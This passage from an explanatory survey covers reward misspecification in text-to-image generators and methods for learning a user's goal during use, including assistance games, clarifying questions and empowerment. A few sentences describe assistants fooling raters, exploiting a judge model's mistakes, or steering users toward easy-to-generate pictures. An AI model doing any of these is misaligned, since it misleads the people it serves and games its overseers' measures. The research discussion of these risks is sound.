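Here $\delta$ is a small change to the picture and $\rho$ limits its size. The program approximates the worst case by taking one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a small change drops one picture's score from 8 to 3 and another's only from 6 to 5.5, training favours the second. Kim and Sim also apply this test to small changes in the generator's parameters.

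During training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, larger drops went with lower PickScores (correlation −0.80). This fits the proposed explanation, but the correlation could also have arisen because both quantities changed as training went on.

The method's results varied widely. Training with AlignProp alone lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, but training with Kim and Sim's addition raised it to 21.53. The score used for training also rose more with the addition, so restraint doesn't always slow progress. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, which had a PickScore of 22.40 before training, ReFL ended at 22.37 without the addition and 22.41 with it. The human evaluation had only 17 participants, which Kim and Sim consider too few to be conclusive.

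This approach can't correct a broad error in taste. If a scorer overrates images of glowing valleys, it will still overrate them after a few pixels are changed.

### Does the choice of divergence matter?

The standard KL penalty is large when a generator draws pictures that the base model rarely draws, but much smaller when it stops drawing pictures that the base model often draws. Suppose the base model $p_0$ draws half watercolours and half glossy renderings, and training produces a model $p$ that draws no watercolours. The standard divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$, is only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p)$, is infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a compromise that compares each model with an even mixture of the two.

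In *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, Sun, Xia and colleagues tested seven penalties of this kind on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a relative of DPO and 400 test prompts. They recommend Jensen-Shannon, which had the highest average on all four preference scores, but its lead was tiny. Its ImageReward average was 0.631, compared with 0.619 for the standard KL penalty and 0.173 for the untrained model. Each of these averages has a margin of error of about 0.09, given how much scores varied between prompts.

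None of the seven penalties clearly protected variety either. The similarity between pictures, as measured by CLIP, rose from 0.80 to about 0.84 or 0.85 under every penalty, although some other measures of variety improved. A developer will probably gain more from testing several strengths of the ordinary penalty than from switching to a different one.

### What no setting can recover

All these methods help preserve what the base model does well, such as a variety of styles or believable hands. A developer who has to use a flawed score should therefore limit how strongly the generator is optimized for it, and use held-out judges and human reviewers to set that limit. However, these methods can't teach the generator the qualities that the score leaves out.

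If the base model draws the sea-only diagram four times as often as the complete one and the scorer rates them equally, the exponential factor in the ratio formula is 1 for every $\beta$. Among these two kinds of diagram, the teacher still gets the complete one only 20 per cent of the time, whether the penalty is strong or weak.

The solution also does not depend on who is asking. A stronger penalty might suit the teacher, and a weaker one might suit a set designer who types the same words, but the generator would need a way to tell them apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the key to dealing with a misspecified reward would be to ask follow-up questions of the person who wrote it. An image generator could ask its user such questions.

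## Learning the goal from the user during use

A program can find out what its user needs during the session by asking questions, offering alternatives and learning from her responses.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out a formal model of this kind of help, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive exactly the same reward. That reward depends on a quantity $\theta$, which describes what the person wants. She knows $\theta$ and the machine does not. Both try to maximise

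$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right]$$

- $s_t$ is the situation at turn $t$, such as the conversation and the pictures so far.
- $a_t^H$ is the person's action, such as answering a question or rejecting a picture.
- $a_t^R$ is the machine's action, such as asking a question or drawing.
- $R$ is the reward they share.
- $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

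The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates it by Bayes' rule after everything the person does:

$$p(\theta \mid a^H, s) \propto p(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is a model of how a person with goal $\theta$ would act. Suppose a user asks for a water-cycle picture, and the assistant assigns a 50 per cent probability to her being a teacher and 50 per cent to her being a set designer. She then adds "for a quiz on Friday". If 1 in 20 teachers would write that, but only 1 in 1,000 set designers, the probability that she is a teacher rises to 98 per cent.

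A preference reward model also learns from people, but its developer trains it before the user arrives, so her answers can't change it. In an assistance game, the assistant learns the user's goal while acting on it. It can start with the sun, sea and cloud, which nearly any water-cycle picture needs, and decide about the puddles once it knows who the viewers are. It gains nothing from asking about details that wouldn't change the picture.

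*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) adds that ordinary preference training discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single responses that people rate highly. It can also reward a response that fools the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal, so fooling them doesn't increase it. This is true in the mathematical model, but anyone who trains a real assistant still has to calculate the reward somehow.

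Laidlaw and colleagues rely on a result from Shah and colleagues (2020), who showed that holding the person's way of acting fixed turns the game into a problem for a single decision-maker who can't see everything that matters. Researchers have many methods for such problems, but the solution will be poor if the model of the person is inaccurate.

That model may need to allow for people who deliberately teach. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve these games. In their solutions, the person acts partly to teach the robot, and the robot interprets the actions that way. A user might similarly choose a diagram with an absurdly large puddle to make clear that puddles matter, and an assistant that took her choice literally would draw far too much water.

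### What a question is worth

Suppose a user has one of two possible goals, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. The right picture is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. A program that guesses the more likely goal scores 0.6 on average. If it asks first, and she answers correctly, it always draws the right picture and scores 1. Subtracting 0.1 for her time and trouble leaves 0.9. Her answer adds 0.4, so asking is better than guessing as long as her time and trouble subtract less than that.

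Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general formula:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[\,U(y) \mid h,a,o\,]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[\,U(y) \mid h\,]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the question, $o$ the answer, $y$ the result the program produces and $U(y)$ its value to the user. The first term is the expected value of the best result after the answer, and the second is the expected value of the best result without it. The table shows the formula applied to variations on the example.

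| Situation | Value of guessing | Value after an answer | Most the question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals at 60% and 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Goals at 95% and 5% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 60% and 40%, but the wrong picture is still worth 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 60% and 40%, but the answer is right only 80% of the time | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the program should ask in the first and last cases and guess in the other two. Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough reason to ask. A question can also be worth asking because its answer makes another question useful. Learning that a picture is for a class may not change the picture, but it makes the pupils' age worth asking about.

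Showing the user both possible pictures is sometimes better than asking which she wants. If the right picture is worth 1 to her, and we subtract 0.02 for making the extra picture and 0.03 for her effort in comparing the two, she ends up with 0.95. She also doesn't have to describe what she wants, or even have a preference before she sees the pictures. But the number of pictures doubles with each independent yes-or-no detail, so five details would take 32 pictures, compared with five questions.

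The user also has to notice the difference that matters. A teacher who hasn't thought about puddles may pick the prettier of two evaporation diagrams. If the program prompted her to describe what her pupils usually get wrong about evaporation, she might remember that they think puddles just vanish.

### A test in Minecraft

Earlier researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one, based on the video game Minecraft. A player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The grid has 1,100 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

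PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts the player's next action and which block belongs in each cell, and a search program uses these predictions to compare plans.

With a simulated player, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the player's own building actions fell from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for a program trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built walls too high and the player knocked off a block, it removed the other extra blocks.

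Much of the work went into modelling the player. After ten minutes, real people had completed 80 per cent of the house, while programs trained to build as efficiently as possible had almost finished it. A program that imitated recordings of people had completed only 41 per cent, probably because its small mistakes added up. Programs that combined imitation with planning completed 75 per cent, and models of this kind generally produced the best assistants.

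The experiment shows that assistance games can work with an enormous number of possible goals. But a Minecraft blueprint specifies every block, so each action is clearly right or wrong, whereas nobody has such a blueprint for a diagram that will teach ten-year-olds about evaporation.

### Choosing among suggested pictures

Image generators can learn from a simpler action, choosing between pictures. Vafa and colleagues measured how well people could copy a target picture by prompting, then recruited 500 more people to compare prompting with choosing. Everyone wrote a first prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some participants then reworded their prompts, while others saw two variations of their current picture in each round and chose one or kept the picture they had.

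To make a variation, the program mixes the picture's starting noise $z$ with fresh noise $\epsilon$:

$$z' = \frac{(1-s)\,z + s\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2 + s^2}}$$

A small $s$ gives a picture close to the current one, and $s=1$ starts again from new noise. The denominator keeps the noise at its usual strength. In one version of the experiment, the program had learned which $s$ to use in each round from 60,000 simulated sessions. The simulated user always picked the picture closest to the target by DreamSim's estimate of visual similarity. DreamSim also scored the real participants' results. The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the target than the first, and by how much on average.

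| Method | Varied pictures: improved | Average gain | Tile patterns: improved | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| Choosing, without training | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
| Choosing, with training | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

Trained suggestions more than doubled the average gain from rewording. For the varied pictures, the gap between 74 and 55 per cent is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit of training the suggestions is less certain, since 74 and 62 per cent differ by less than two standard errors.

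The comparison probably favours choosing somewhat, because participants who chose among pictures could keep a good one, while the others were judged on whatever their last prompt produced. A fairer test would let both groups submit their favourite. This method also changes only the noise, not the prompt, so it is better suited to adjusting a composition than to adding something the user never mentioned, such as a puddle.

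*Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) varies the prompt instead. Its system, PASTA, shows the user 16 pictures in four columns, with each column made from a different expansion of her prompt. She picks the column with the best picture, PASTA writes new expansions, and this continues for five turns. Each turn, a language model proposes 25 candidate expansions. PASTA estimates how much each would contribute to the user's eventual satisfaction and shows pictures from the best four, with limits that keep the expansions varied. An expansion can contribute because she is likely to enjoy its pictures or because her reaction will reveal her taste.

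About 100 people supplied more than 7,000 five-turn sessions for training. Nabati and colleagues used these and existing collections of votes to build a simulated user with several types of taste, which produced over 30,000 more sessions. Accuracy at predicting people's choices levelled off at about 16 types, and even a moderate number gave roughly 70 per cent. Because PASTA matches users to types of taste it has already learned, it can adapt within a few choices, whereas a personal reward model has to learn more from each new user.

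In tests with people, PASTA did better than an untrained language model when trained on the human sessions, slightly worse when trained only on the simulated sessions, and best when trained on both. When people compared final pictures directly, the version trained on both showed an 85 per cent relative improvement over the untrained model. If this means 85 per cent more wins, with no ties, people preferred its pictures in about 65 comparisons out of 100. The advantage fell to 20 per cent when the researchers switched to a different image generator without retraining PASTA.

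### Image generators that ask questions

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built agents that question the user before drawing. Each agent keeps a "belief graph" of the things that might appear in the picture, their properties and how they relate. For a prompt about a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 35 per cent probability that the picture includes a fork, which the user hasn't mentioned, and a 9 per cent probability that the food is American. Users can see the graph and correct it directly.

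One version chooses its question by multiplying a detail's importance by its entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \text{importance} \times \Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

If four cuisines are equally likely, the entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Multiplying this by an importance of 0.9 gives the cuisine a score of 1.25. Four equally likely kinds of wood with an importance of 0.2 score 0.28, so the agent asks about the cuisine first. This order would be wrong for a furniture catalogue, where the table matters more. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about importance, but their agents don't allow for it.

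They tested their agents with a simulated user who answered from a detailed description of a target picture. On 30 artistic scenes, VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture fits a description, rose from 0.35 with no questions to 0.69 after 15 questions chosen with this formula. It reached 0.96 with a language model that read the conversation and followed written advice on asking good questions. A language model that also read the belief graph reached 0.86, because it relied too heavily on importance estimates that were sometimes wrong. The graph may still help users see the agent's assumptions. Gemini 1.5 models ran the agents, wrote the descriptions of these scenes and scored the results, so a weakness shared across these roles could have raised the scores.

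People also ranked the pictures by how close they came to the target. An agent's picture came first in roughly 80 per cent of cases or more, but there were three agents and only one plain generator, so chance would give 75 per cent. A fairer comparison is between the plain generator and the agent with the best VQAScore. When people ranked the pictures on content, that agent came first 37 per cent of the time on the artistic scenes, against 13 per cent for the plain generator. On another collection, ImageInWords, the figures were 24 and 22 per cent.

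*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* describes a system that asks users questions and shows the possible answers as pictures. If a user requests "an app icon for hiking", the system asks what the main element should be and shows a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. It uses the same random seed for all the options, so they differ mainly in the feature being asked about. Like one of Hahn's agents, it favours important questions whose answers are uncertain.

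In a study with 128 people who chose their own design ideas, half used this system and half wrote ordinary prompts. Those who answered the system's questions rated the match between their idea and the result at 21.8 out of 28, against 18.2 for those who wrote prompts. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Users considered 53 per cent of the questions useful, and some wanted a way to skip a question or go back. The researchers did not check whether the pictures worked for their intended purpose.

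### Training a model to ask better questions

By October 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues had trained a language model to ask such questions. They started with long descriptions of photographs, split each into small details and hid between 1 and 15 of them. Another language model turned the remaining details into an ordinary request. The assistant then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what it asked. Finally, the assistant wrote a prompt for the image generator, and a judge model checked which of the hidden details it contained. The reward is

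$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{total weight of the recovered details}}{\text{total weight of all the hidden details}}$$

where a detail's weight stands for its importance. With equal weights, recovering four of five hidden details earns 0.8. The researchers ran 32 conversations for each request and reinforced those that recovered more than the group's average, much as Flow-GRPO reinforces the best of a group of pictures.

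When allowed one question per hidden detail, the original model recovered 28 per cent of the details and the trained model recovered 78 per cent. Without questions, the original recovered 15 per cent and the trained model 14 per cent, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

The model also helped real people in a study with 76 participants and 456 rounds. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The table compares the trained model with the original.

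| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model helped people make images closer to the photograph with fewer questions and in less time, although they had to read and write more. The gain in similarity nearly doubled but is still small on a scale where identical pictures score 1. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, as in other copying tests.

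### Helping without inferring a goal

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes a different approach for cases where the person's goal is too hard to work out. The assistant tries to increase the person's influence over what happens next, which researchers call her empowerment. The measure is the mutual information $I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)$, or how much her current action $a_t^H$ reveals about a later situation $s^+$. The assistant maximises the total over time:

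$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Suppose an image editor has four buttons that a user presses equally often. Her choice of button carries 2 bits of information about the result if each one reliably leads to a different picture, and none if the program ignores the buttons. An assistant that increased this information would make her controls more effective without having to know which picture she wants.

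An earlier method, *AvE* (2020), added an estimate of empowerment to an ordinary reward. It estimated a person's options from the variety of situations that random actions could lead to, which works poorly in complicated environments. The newer method trains neural networks to predict the future with and without the person's action as an input, then rewards the assistant when including the action changes the prediction a lot.

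In two layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, it did much better than a method that inferred the person's reward:

| Layout | Empowerment | Inferring the reward | *AvE* | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

A simulated cook stood in for the person, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would help real people.

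The paper also proves a link between empowerment and reward. If $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward over all the goals she might have, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses good actions, then for a long enough time horizon

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. But the theorem assumes that the user's possible goals are spread evenly over every situation, and that every situation can be reached. These assumptions fit pictures poorly, since nearly every possible arrangement of pixels is noise that nobody wants. The guarantee also covers only the average over goals, so a particular user could still get less.

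Empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. The paper gives the example of a couple who have fewer choices of holiday after having a child, though an assistant shouldn't discourage them from becoming parents. A user who is happy with her diagram wants to save it and stop, not to make every further click more powerful. An editor could also raise measured empowerment by making each button apply a different garish background. An assistant that maximizes empowerment avoids estimating the user's goal, but it still optimizes a proxy, because it uses influence as a substitute for usefulness.

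### Do these methods avoid a new proxy?

Users can judge pictures themselves, but most systems that learn from users are trained before those users try them, so developers still need a score as a proxy for the users' judgment. Vafa and colleagues used DreamSim, Nabati and colleagues used a model of human taste, and Pranav M R and colleagues used a count of recovered details. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots with one language model acting as the user and another judging whether the task is done. An assistant trained this way could exploit the judge's mistakes, just as an image generator exploits a reward model's.

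If every hidden detail has the same weight, asking how many clouds to draw counts as much toward the score as asking which way an arrow points. Pranav M R and colleagues also had a language model estimate how important each detail was, but scores with and without these weights were almost identical (correlation of at least 0.985). A user with an unusual purpose may care about one detail far more than a language model would estimate.

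A mistake of this kind does less harm here than in ordinary reward training, where a score that overrates sunsets can fill every picture with them. If a score overrates questions about clouds, the system wastes the user's time by asking too many, but she can still reject the result. In several of these studies, the gains from training on proxies also carried over to real people. This isn't guaranteed, since PASTA got slightly worse after training on simulated users alone.

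The assistant's model of the user can also be wrong. PASTA assumes that people choose the pictures they like best, but someone may favour the first column or click at random when tired. Another common mistake is to treat a person who is still making up her mind as if she already knew what she wanted. Suppose an assistant assumes that a user picks her preferred style 95 per cent of the time. After she picks plain diagrams over decorated ones three times, it calculates a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that she prefers plain ones. If she is still exploring and picks her eventual favourite only 60 per cent of the time, the correct figure is 77 per cent, and the assistant will stop showing her decorated diagrams too soon.

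*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated a robot assisting a person who was still learning which of several options paid best. The assistance worked well when the robot's model allowed for her learning, but when the robot assumed she already knew the best option, she could earn less than she would have alone. Developers of image generators can reduce this risk by modelling how the user learns, occasionally offering a different kind of picture and making choices easy to undo.

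Suggestions can also change what people want, whereas in the original assistance game $\theta$ is fixed and the person knows it from the start. Some participants in the study of visual questions said that the options had helped them find details they hadn't thought of. One participant began with a 21-word request for a bedroom and ended with a 160-word prompt that included pastel murals and pop art. She may have discovered what she liked or simply accepted what the system offered. Users chose "Other" in fewer than 5 per cent of their answers, which could mean that the options were good or that typing an alternative was too much trouble.

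Human designers influence their clients too, and many clients hire them partly for their ideas. Influence becomes a problem when the system benefits from it. An assistant rewarded for satisfying users could steer them towards pictures that are easy to generate, and the users might never realise what they had missed. To detect this, a developer can ask users to write down their purpose before they see any options, vary the options between users, and check later whether the picture served that purpose.

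The most obvious drawback of learning the goal during use is that it demands the user's attention. A PASTA user looks at 80 pictures in five turns, and the median round in the study by Pranav M R and colleagues took about 7 minutes. Participants in that study answered a median of three questions before stopping, so an assistant can't count on users answering many more. The trained model also tended to stop too early when it could choose how many questions to ask, and training it with impatient simulated users brought no clear benefit.

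In principle, the assistant should follow the value-of-a-question formula and ask only when a wrong guess would be worse for the user than having to answer the question. A birthday card may need no questions. For the water-cycle diagram, one question about what the pupils find confusing could be more useful than ten about colours and layout. But the formula can't generate that question. The assistant has to learn to think of it in training, and it may never do so if the reward counts only visual details from photographs.
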